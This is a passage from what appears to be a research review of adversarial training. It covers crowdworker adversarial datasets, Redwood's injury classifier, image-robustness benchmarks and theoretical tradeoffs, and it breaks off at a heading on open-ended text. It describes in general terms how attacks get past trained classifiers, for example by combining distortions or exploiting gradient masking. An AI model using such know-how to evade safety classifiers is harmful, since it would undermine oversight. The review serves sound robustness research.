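After training on questions that crowdworkers wrote to fool it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions. Its SQuAD score also fell by more than 30 points. This is consistent with dmz's view that Redwood's classifier was too small to learn much from its adversarial examples.

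### A second randomised study with the opposite result

*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) also used random assignment, dividing writers into twenty groups. The study mainly tested software that suggests questions to writers, but two groups worked without it. One of these was offered a bonus for fooling a model, while the other worked with no model. Each of the twenty groups supplied 2,000 training questions, and the researchers trained ELECTRA on each set.

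Training on adversarial questions gave an average F1 score of 58.8 across the same twelve outside sets, compared with 52.0 for training on standard questions. It gave higher scores on all twelve, though by only 0.1 points on SQuAD. It also raised scores by about six to ten points on the three adversarial sets.

#### Attempts and successes

The two studies differ in how often the writers fooled the model. In the 2021 study, ELECTRA had already trained on adversarial questions, and fewer than 2% of the adversarial group's questions were valid and fooled it, so almost all of the adversarial training data consisted of failed attempts. Kaushik and colleagues found that training on a random sample of attempts lowered scores on the outside sets by one to three points, while training only on successful attempts lowered them by six to ten. People seem to write useful questions when they try to fool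 a model, and much of the drop seems to come from discarding the attempts that fail.

This does not fully explain why the result reversed, because the random sample still did slightly worse than standard questions. But going by the published counts, at least half of the questions in that sample had fooled BERT, so it was much closer than the 2021 data to a set containing only questions that fooled the model. The distinction also matters for the injury classifier, because Redwood's contractors could submit a handwritten snippet only after it scored below the limit.

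#### Amount of data and number of rounds

The 2021 study also used less data, and Bartolo and colleagues note that adversarial collection tends to help more when data is scarce, probably because the examples are more varied. But *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) found the reverse on a different task, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph.

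The researchers collected 20 rounds of data on just ten paragraphs. One group of workers wrote without a model, another against a model that stayed the same, and a third against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 to 7,700 passed checking. To test the results, the researchers and invited specialists wrote about 1,000 new sentences on the same paragraphs without a model.

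After each of the first four rounds, when each group had supplied roughly 1,500 usable sentences, the standard data produced the most accurate model. By round 20 the order had reversed. A model trained on data from the regularly updated loop reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on standard data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People scored 93.2%. Each sentence in the updated loop cost about twice as much as a standard one, though Wallace and colleagues consider it better value in the long run.

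In one study, adversarial data did better than the comparison data with 2,000 examples. In the other, it did worse with about 1,500 examples and better with 7,000. The amount of data alone cannot explain the disagreement.

Comparison with the group that worked against an unchanging model helps separate the effect of more data from that of more updates. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the final datasets, it reached 83.1% accuracy with standard data, 84.6% with data written against the unchanging model and 85.8% with data written against the updated one. The data written against the unchanging model therefore gave more than half of the full 2.7-point gain.

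On two outside test sets, models trained on any of the three datasets did about as well as the model the researchers had started with, so the gains did not carry over to other texts, but the training did no harm there. Running more rounds made the model better at the ten paragraphs, including on sentences that nobody had written to fool it, but did not produce the wider robustness that Kaushik and colleagues had also failed to find.

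#### Mixing in ordinary data

Developers usually add adversarial examples to ordinary data instead of replacing it. When Bartolo and colleagues added adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set of 87,599 questions in 2020, RoBERTa no longer did worse on ordinary questions. It scored 86.3 on SQuAD when trained without the adversarial questions and between 86.5 and 86.7 when trained with them. Its score on the questions written to beat RoBERTa still rose from 26.7 to as much as 45.9.

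Kaushik and colleagues saw a similar recovery, but only on the kind of data they had mixed in. RoBERTa answered 41.4% of questions from the original dataset exactly right when trained only on questions that had fooled BERT. Adding 23,100 original questions to the training data raised this to 72.6%, close to the 73.5% it reached when trained on the original questions alone.

On the twelve outside sets, however, RoBERTa averaged 42.2% when trained on the mixture and 46.6% when trained on the original questions alone (both calculated from the published scores). Adding the adversarial questions made it worse on unfamiliar ordinary text, though its score on familiar text barely changed. Adding the same number of standard questions instead raised the average to 47.7%.

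This makes Redwood's finding of no measurable loss less reassuring. About 89% of the final classifier's training data was ordinary, and the team measured the loss on text from the same generator, where mixing in ordinary data should protect a model best. Nobody measured the loss on ordinary stories from other sources.

#### A few writers and a few tricks

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on whether models learn more than their attackers' habits. Its 162,865 training examples were collected in three rounds, again by having workersýwrite sentences for a model to judge as following from a passage or not. From the second round on, workers faced a randomly chosen version of RoBERTa each time, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

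Some workers contributed only to the test data, so the models had never seen their writing. Models trained on all three rounds scored three to five percentage points lower on these workers' examples than on the whole test set, though Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible. RoBERTa, for example, scored 53.7% on the whole set and 49.7% on the new writers' part. Without the adversarial data, it had scored 32.8% and 33.7%, so the new writers' examples were not harder to begin with. Adversarial training therefore raised its score by about 21 points overall and 16 points on new writers' examples. By this measure, roughly three quarters of the improvement carried over to new writers, and the rest probably depended on familiar writing styles.

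This is close to the test with new attackers that Redwood's study lacked. But these writers had the same instructions and interface as the others, so their attacks were unseen only in the weakest sense.

Updating the model seems to make workers vary their tricks. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, 38% of the sampled examples relied on numbers, such as working out someone's age from dates. By the third round, fewer than 20% did. Wallace and colleagues scored how similar each sentence was to its nearest neighbour in the same dataset, with higher scores meaning more alike. The average was 41.2 for standard data, 41.9 for data from workers facing the unchanging model and 39.5 for data from workers facing the updated one. The differences are small, but they support dmz's wish for more frequent retraining.

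Even so, training on earlier rounds helped models little in later ones. BERT's results show this best, because workers in the second and third rounds were attacking RoBERTa and so weren't selecting examples for BERT's failures in particular. Without adversarial training, BERT got 28.8% of the third-round test right. Training on the first two rounds raised this only to 33.4%, about what guessing among the three labels would achieve, and adding the third round's training data raised it to 46.1%. The third round also drew on new kinds of text, such as news and fiction, which may account for part of the difficulty.

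The attackers' working time did not increase much. They needed an average of 199 seconds for each confirmed failure in the first round and 284 seconds in the third, when they faced a stronger type of model that had trained on more than 60,000 examples from the earlier rounds.

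## Image experiments: training on one kind of distortion and testing on others

The crowdworker studies provide little evidence about attacks of a different kind. Image researchers can test these directly by training a classifier on photographs distorted in one way, such as by tiny shifts in colour, and then testing it on photographs distorted in another, such as by simulated snow.

Programs generate these attacks, so researchers can run thousands of them and limit how much each one can change the image. Researchers also know the correct label in advance, because adding snow to a photo of a dog doesn't change its label.

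### How the distortions work

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, ranging from 0 to 255. The simplest attacks add a change $\delta_i$ to each number and keep one of these three quantities below a limit:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The $L_\infty$ limit, which Mądry and colleagues used, caps the largest single change, so the attacker typically shifts almost every number a little. Under the $L_2$ limit, the attacker can make small changes everywhere or large ones in a few places. A limit of 2,400 lets the attacker shift every number by about 6, or about 89 of them by the full 255. The $L_1$ limit caps the sum of all the changes and leaves the most room for large changes to a few pixels. A limit of 612,000 lets the attacker shift every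 number by only about 4, or 2,400 of them by the full 255.

Other attacks change the whole picture. Rotation attacks tilt it and slide it a few pixels sideways. Elastic warping moves parts of it short distances, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched unevenly. The JPEG attack alters the wave patterns that JPEG compression uses to store a picture.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) added attacks that use fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with striped patterns. In the snow attack, a program searches for the flake brightness and angle that mislead the model. This optimised snow misled classifiers even though its flakes were fainter than those of randomly drawn snow, which had little effect.

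These distortions are easy to see at large sizes. At the largest sizes, some may confuse people too, so the assumption that the correct label stays the same is weakest there.

### A grid of 32 attacks

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study by the same team, covered five of these distortions: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, $L_1$, JPEG and elastic warping. Each was applied at six or seven sizes, for a total of 32 attacks. The researchers trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, against each attack and tested every copy on all 32. They used photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

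For each photograph, the attack picked a wrong class at random and searched for a change that would push the model towards that class. The search used the gradients of the model under test, so the attacks adapted to each hardened network. They also ran for more steps in testing than in training, usually 50 instead of 10. But causing any wrong answer is easier than causing a particular one, so the accuracies probably overstate the networks' robustness.

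The grid includes many sizes because a single size can mislead. In the team's later study, a network trained on $L_2$ changes seemed to resist small elastic warps well, but tests with large warps showed that its robustness had not transferred. Kang and colleagues set the smallest size of each attack so that a network trained on it would do about as well as an ordinary network does on unattacked images. The largest size had to either cut accuracy substantially, even after training, or confuse people. When they deliberately chose uneven ranges, the $L_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full grid.

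Training on elastic warping transferred poorly to other attacks. Networks trained this way were more accurate on warped images than on images under any other attack. Training on warps of size 4 or more generally made networks more resistant to warps that large, but lowered their accuracy against all the other attacks, a loss that testing only on warped images would have missed.

$L_2$ training transferred better than the more widely used $L_\infty$ training. Networks trained on $L_2$ changes were slightly less accurate against $L_\infty$ attacks than networks trained on $L_\infty$ changes, but more accurate against everything else. This held at every size where $L_\infty$ training was useful, so the choice of size cannot explain the difference.

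### Six distortions kept out of training

The later study turned this approach into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Developers may train on $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ changes, but six distortions are reserved for testing: $L_1$, elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. For a network trained on $L_\infty$ changes, most of these are a different kind of attack, which is the fourth of the five degrees of "unseen".

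Attacks differ in strength, so 30% accuracy against one may be a better result than 50% against another. Kang and colleagues handle this by comparing a network with others that trained on the attack in question. The score for attack $A$ is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)$ is the network's accuracy under the attack at size $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that ResNet-50 reached at that size after training on the same attack. If a network averages 20% accuracy in snow and the snow-trained networks average 60%, it scores 33. The final column below averages this score over the six reserved distortions.

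| Training | Clean accuracy | $L_\infty$ score | $L_2$ score | Mean score on six unseen distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $L_\infty$, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, size 150 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
| $L_2$, size 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
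| $L_2$, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$, size 8, and $L_2$, size 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| Ordinary, 1,000 classes | 94.2% | 2.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Same, larger network (ResNeXt-101) | 95.9% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 13.4 |
| Same larger network, about 1 billion images | 97.1% | 3.0 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| AugMix, 1,000 classes | 95.1% | 6.1 | 13.4 | 23.2 |

The last four networks were trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and then tested on 100 of them, so their clean accuracy is not comparable with that of the others.

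Some robustness transferred. The best $L_2$ training raised the mean score on unseen distortions from 14.0 to 50.7. Scores rose substantially on all of these distortions except fog, even on snow and warping, which have little in common with the limited pixel changes used in training. But networks trained on a given distortion could score above 80 on it, and often above 90, so a large gap remained.

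Training on larger $L_\infty$ distortions eventually reduced transfer. As the training size rose from 4 to 32, the score on the trained attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the mean score on unseen distortions fell from 42.3 to 31.8 and clean accuracy dropped by 13 points. The $L_2$ score fell from 73.6 to 41.9, even though $L_2$ attacks also just change pixel values. A developer who tested only on $L_\infty$ changes would have preferred the size-32 network, although the size-4 network was better at everything else.

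The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on how strong the adversarial training is. The mildest $L_2$ training almost doubled the score on unseen distortions and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. At size 600, the score reached 40.0 and the loss was 2 points. Raising the score further, to 50.7, lowered clean accuracy by another 8 points. Light adversarial training therefore seems to barely reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, similar to the result for Redwood's classifier, but the networks with the highest scores on unseen distortions made noticeably more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

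### Training on several distortions at once

In ImageNet-UA, training on more kinds of attack barely helped against unseen distortions. Training on both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes took twice as much computing as $L_2$ training alone and raised the best mean score from 50.7 to 50.9. Adding $L_\infty$ attacks to $L_1$ training gave a worse network than $L_1$ training alone at the same size.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether a network can at least resist all the attacks it trains on. They applied every attack to each training image and trained the network either on all the results or only on the most damaging one. The computation needed for training therefore grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

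One experiment on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 combined $L_\infty$ changes with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. A network trained only on $L_\infty$ changes was 71.0% accurate against them but, judging by the published averages, only about 9% accurate against rotation. An undefended network was 5.9% accurate against rotation, so almost no robustness had transferred. None transferred in the other direction, since the network trained on rotation was 0.0% accurate against $L_\infty$ changes.

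A network trained on the more damaging of the two attacks was 65.7% accurate against an attacker who could choose either one for each picture, compared with 8.7% for the network trained on $L_\infty$ changes and 0.0% for the one trained on rotation. This was still below the 71.0% that the $L_\infty$ network reached against $L_\infty$ changes alone. Across their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh found that training on several attacks together usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training on each one separately. They also proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable for a simple artificial task.

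The networks trained on two attacks also reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they may have memorised those images instead of learning features that stay predictive under both attacks.

#### Mixing familiar attacks

Tramèr and Boneh then let the attacker combine part of a rotation with part of a pixel change, such as half of each, instead of choosing one in full. The network had trained on both distortions but never on a combination of them, and its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

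Combining two kinds of pixel change, $L_\infty$ and $L_1$, did much less damage, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 58.0%. The effect of combining distortions therefore depends on how different they are. The rotation result is discouraging for anyone choosing a list of attacks to train on, because an attacker can get around the list by combining attacks that are already on it.

#### Training that defeats the search

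Adversarial training can fail even on handwritten digits, which researchers had often considered too easy a test. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together. It appeared to resist all three when the attacks used gradients, but its accuracy fell to about 50% against attacks that use only the network's outputs.

Most pixels in these pictures are black, with a value of zero. The network's first layer had learned to filter out any brightness below the $L_\infty$ limit, so a permitted $L_\infty$ change to a black pixel had no effect. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attack may brighten a pixel past that limit and change the network's answer. These damaging inputs still existed after training, but the attacks used in training could not find them because they follow gradients, and the gradient stays at zero until the pixel crosses the threshold. Researchers call this gradient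 masking.

This resembles dmz's suspicion about telltale signs in the injury classifier. With images, however, the researchers could measure how much of the robustness was real by running a different search for the same kind of change (the third degree of "unseen").

### Perceptual limits, larger networks and more data

In 2021 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, which doesn't require a list of distortions. It limits the attacker by how different the altered picture looks from the original, as estimated by a neural network, instead of by how much the pixel values change. The permitted changes therefore include slight versions of many distortions. They exclude any change that the network wrongly rates as large. A limit tight enough to keep changes hard to see also excludes heavy fog and snow.

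Larger networks and datasets alone helped little in ImageNet-UA. Moving from ResNet-50 to the much larger ResNeXt-101 raised the mean score on unseen distortions by 0.2 points, and training ResNeXt-101 on about a billion images added another 5.6. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training picture, helped more, raising ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2. It uses no attacks in training, and it also raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points. But it gave almost no protection against optimised $L_\infty$ changes, where the score was only 6.1.

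These results concern ordinary training. More data has helped adversarial training considerably, at least against the kind of attack used in training. The best evidence for this comes from a public leaderboard.

### The best current scores

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking allows the attacker to shift each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. In April 2026, the leader was still a network published in 2024 and trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images. It classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. A network with standard training on the same list classified 94.78% of unaltered images and 0.0% of attacked ones correctly.

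Accuracy on attacked images has improved, but progress has slowed. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, compared with 65.87% for the best entry from 2020 and 71.07% for the best from 2023. Accuracy on clean images has also risen, from 87.14% for the Mądry network to 93.68% for the leading network, which is about one percentage point below an ordinary network on this dataset. This gap somewhat understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network is smaller and was trained without the extra images.

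More worrying, the CIFAR-10 leader's accuracy is 20 points lower on attacked pictures than on ordinary ones. The gap is almost 33 points on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, where the leader on RobustBench scored 75.22% on ordinary pictures and 42.66% on attacked ones. The best CIFAR-10 network still gets more than a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, even though researchers have worked on this attack for years and know its exact limits. High-stakes reliability would require an error rate thousands of times lower, against attackers who may exceed those limits.

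AutoAttack is also a fixed test that developers can tune their defences to, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. These attacks can change the result a lot. One network that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack fell to 64.20% when evaluators added attacks built on a related network. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under further attacks.

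Measured robustness also depends on the attack software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of 102 attacks, scored by how close each came to the smallest successful changes found by any of them. One well-known attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. A developer using the second library could wrongly conclude that a model is robust because the weaker version of the attack failed to fool it.

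The size of the attack can also decide which defence looks best. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 hardened networks at many attack sizes. When the size of the $L_2$ attacks differed from the one RobustBench uses, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks changed rank by at least five places. Under $L_\infty$ attacks, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. These tests cover only the second degree of "unseen", the same attack made stronger or weaker, and all of the attacks changed pixel values within a limit. A high rank is therefore weak evidence about how a network will perform under fog, warping or a distortion that nobody has programmed yet.

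## What proofs say about transfer and the cost in accuracy

In the image experiments, heavy adversarial training lowered clean accuracy, and training on one distortion could leave a network weaker against others. Experiments alone cannot settle whether a better method would avoid these losses. Theorists have therefore studied artificial tasks simple enough that they can calculate how well the best possible classifier would do. They have proved that both losses are unavoidable on some of these tasks, but disagree about how closely real data resembles them.

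### One reliable feature and many fragile ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with two equally common classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

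The first number, or feature, matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. The others are almost pure noise, centred slightly above zero for one class and slightly below it for the other. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, each weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise, so the sign of the average is correct more than 99% of the time.

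The attacker may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.06. That is too little to turn the first feature from $+1$ into $-1$, but enough to move the centre of every weak feature from 0.03 to $-0.03$. A classifier that relies on their average then gets fewer than 1% of inputs right.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy when the attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input, is at most

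$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most $19 \times 0.01$, or 19%. The first feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs. The classifier can make mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right by following the weak features instead. The attacker now reverses the weak features on the other 95% of inputs. The altered inputs look exactly like the 5%, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all inputs. On the remaining inputs, the attack makes every feature point the wrong way, and a classifier could be right there only by making mistakes on ordinary inputs, which count toward the same 1%.

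Each additional percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the limit on accuracy under attack by 19 points. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points here. More data cannot reduce this loss, because the attacked inputs are statistically identical to ordinary inputs with the opposite label.

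### When resisting one attack means failing another

Tramèr and Boneh used almost the same task to study transfer between attacks. They arranged the features in a grid, like pixels, and let a second attacker rotate or shift the grid slightly. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them does not affect their average. The classifier can use the reliable feature only if its position is predictable, and the second attacker can hide it among the others.

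A classifier that resists small pixel changes has to rely on the one strong feature, so rotation defeats it. A classifier that resists rotation can ignore every position where that feature might end up and average the rest, but small pixel changes then defeat it. If the second attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, every classifier satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\text{pixel}} + R_{\text{rotation}}\right) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

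where each $R$ is the error rate under one attack. The last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ as $N$ grows. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error rate of one half, so for large $N$ no classifier does much better than that on average across the two attacks.

For $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes, the limit is exactly one half. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but has far too little to reverse thousands of weak ones. If the $L_\infty$ attacker reverses the weak features of a positive input and the $L_1$ attacker reverses the strong feature of a negative input, the two results look the same, so the classifier is wrong about one of them whichever answer it gives.

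Robustness can therefore fail to transfer for reasons that no training method can fix. But Tramèr and Boneh caution that their task is much simpler than real data. In their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks did far better than guessing, even when the attacker could choose either one. Photographs evidently contain features that survive both attacks, even if networks do not learn them without training on both.

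### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, challenged the idea that robustness must reduce accuracy on real images by measuring how similar pictures from different classes can be. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, but even the most similar training pictures from different classes differed by 0.212 in at least one value. The margin was narrowest in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the gap was 0.094 for the same attack size after they excluded three faulty examples.

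Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy. In all four datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, the gap between classes is more than twice the usual attack size, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

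The task of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap between its classes. Its random features overlap, and the attacker can move the centre of one class onto the centre of the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy in practice comes from current training methods. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training pictures but only 43.5% of attacked test pictures. On SVHN, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. An ordinary network with dropout was still more accurate on clean pictures, at 96.7%.

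This is a strong argument against the claim that tiny pixel changes make some loss of accuracy inevitable. But Yang and colleagues measured the gap between classes only for pictures in the datasets, and unseen pictures from different classes may lie closer together. The nearest-class classifier also requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, so its existence does not show that it can be learned from 50,000 examples.

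### How much of the cost comes from limited data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a task in which a good robust classifier exists but takes many examples to learn. Inputs from the two classes scatter around opposite points, $\theta$ and $-\theta$, in $d$ dimensions. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of roughly $d^{1/4}$, while the coordinates of $\theta$ are of size 1 on average. One labelled example is enough to build a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, but resisting $L_\infty$ changes of size $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples.

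The square root comes from noise in the learned weights. If the classifier averages $n$ examples to estimate $\theta$, each weight is off by about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. These errors mostly cancel on an ordinary input, which gets a score of about $d$ in favour of the right class. An attacker can shift each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ so that its weight's error counts against the right class, which lowers the score by about $\varepsilon d \times d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. This drop is smaller than $d$ only when $n$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method needs substantially fewer examples.

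The need for extra examples depends on the type of data. When every feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, rounding each one to the nearer value undoes any small change, so the extra examples are unnecessary. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why networks can resist $L_\infty$ attacks on them so easily.

#### Why correct extra examples can hurt

Schmidt's result concerns accuracy under attack. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that limited data can also explain the loss of clean accuracy, even when every label is correct and a perfect classifier exists.

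Their simplest example has three features. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_3$, and the learner always chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. After seeing only the input $(0,0,1)$ with value 1, it chooses weights $(0,0,1)$, which miss the effect of $x_1$. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$, whose correct value is also 1, changes the weights to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The weight on $x_1$ is now closer to the truth, but $x_2$ has a weight of $\tfrac12$ when it should have none. If $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$ in ordinary data, the new error on $x_2$ outweighs the improvement on $x_1$. With variances of 10 and 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Enough further examples would correct both weights.

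Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found, especially with handwritten digits, that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when data was scarce and hurt it when data was plentiful. The two findings may be compatible, because Raghunathan and colleagues describe a proof by Min and others for a simple model in which the loss of accuracy first grows with more data and then disappears. It disappears only if the attacks are weak, and persists when they are strong enough to change the correct answer.

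#### Using unlabelled data

The additional examples do not all need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out that robustness mainly requires a classifier's answer to stay the same when an input is slightly altered, which a developer can check without knowing the right answer. In their method, robust self-training, the developer first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures. This classifier is vulnerable to attacks but accurate on unattacked pictures, so it can guess labels for the unlabelled ones. The developer then adversarially trains a new classifier on both the labelled pictures and those with guessed labels.

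For Schmidt's task, Carmon and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed for good clean accuracy is also enough for high robust accuracy, given enough unlabelled examples. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) proved in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* that plentiful unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed beyond this task too. If only half of the unlabelled data belongs to the task, Carmon's analysis requires twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many unlabelled examples in total.

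Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear prediction without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never increases the error on ordinary inputs. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled pictures:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
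| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra pictures recovered more than half of the lost clean accuracy and also improved robustness. But they helped the ordinary network too, so a 4.6-point gap remained between the two kinds of training on the same data.

Recent theory also suggests that limited data does not explain all of the loss of accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses simplified language-model architectures that learn a task from examples in their input, and proves that they lose clean accuracy even with unlimited training tasks and examples. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that for sufficiently flexible two-class classifiers, the boundary between the classes moves from its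 ideal position by a distance at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, depending on how smooth the ideal boundary is. The number of mistakes this causes depends on how much data lies near the boundary. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a small move is enough to cause many mistakes.

### Bounds for unseen attacks

All these arguments about accuracy assume that the developer knows which changes the attacker can make. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked what a developer can conclude when the attacker has more options than the training covered. They write $S(x)$ for the altered versions of input $x$ allowed in training and $T(x)$ for the larger set available to the real attacker. $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses over these sets. Because $T(x)$ is larger, $L_T$ can be much higher than $L_S$.

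Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a part $h$, which turns an input into a list of internal features, and a final part that turns those features into an answer. They define the variation of $h$ over a set of changes $N$ as the greatest distance that permitted changes can put between two versions of the same input's features, averaged over inputs:

$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

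If no change in $T$ moves the features far, no attack in $T$ can increase the loss by much. The increase is at most $\rho\,\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}\,V(h,T)$, where $\rho$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}$ limit how quickly the loss and the final part can change. But the developer does not know $T$ and so cannot measure $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that a function $s$ links it to the variation that the developer can measure:

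$$V(h,T) \le s\big(V(h,S)\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma_{\mathcal{G}}\; s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The function must hold for every $h$ that training could produce, and it must approach zero as the measured variation does. This is a strong assumption about how the trained and untrained attacks are related. If training used only unaltered inputs, for instance, $V(h,S)$ would be zero for every network, including those whose features change drastically under attack, so no such function would exist. The same problem can arise when a new attack alters something that the trained attack does not.

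Dai and colleagues proved that a suitable function exists for certain linear feature extractors when both attacks limit the size of pixel changes. For neural networks they had only measurements, which covered only $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ changes. Across 315 saved versions of networks for each type of training attack, variation under the larger attack stayed below a modest multiple of variation under the attack used in training.

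Dai and colleagues also trained networks to keep the measured variation low. One CIFAR-10 network trained on $L_\infty$ changes had 2.5% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among larger pixel changes, warping and recolouring. Adding a penalty on variation raised this to 12.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. The method improves transfer, but 12.6% is still very low, and they acknowledge that their bounds can be too loose to predict the loss from an unseen attack.

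### What fails for open-ended text

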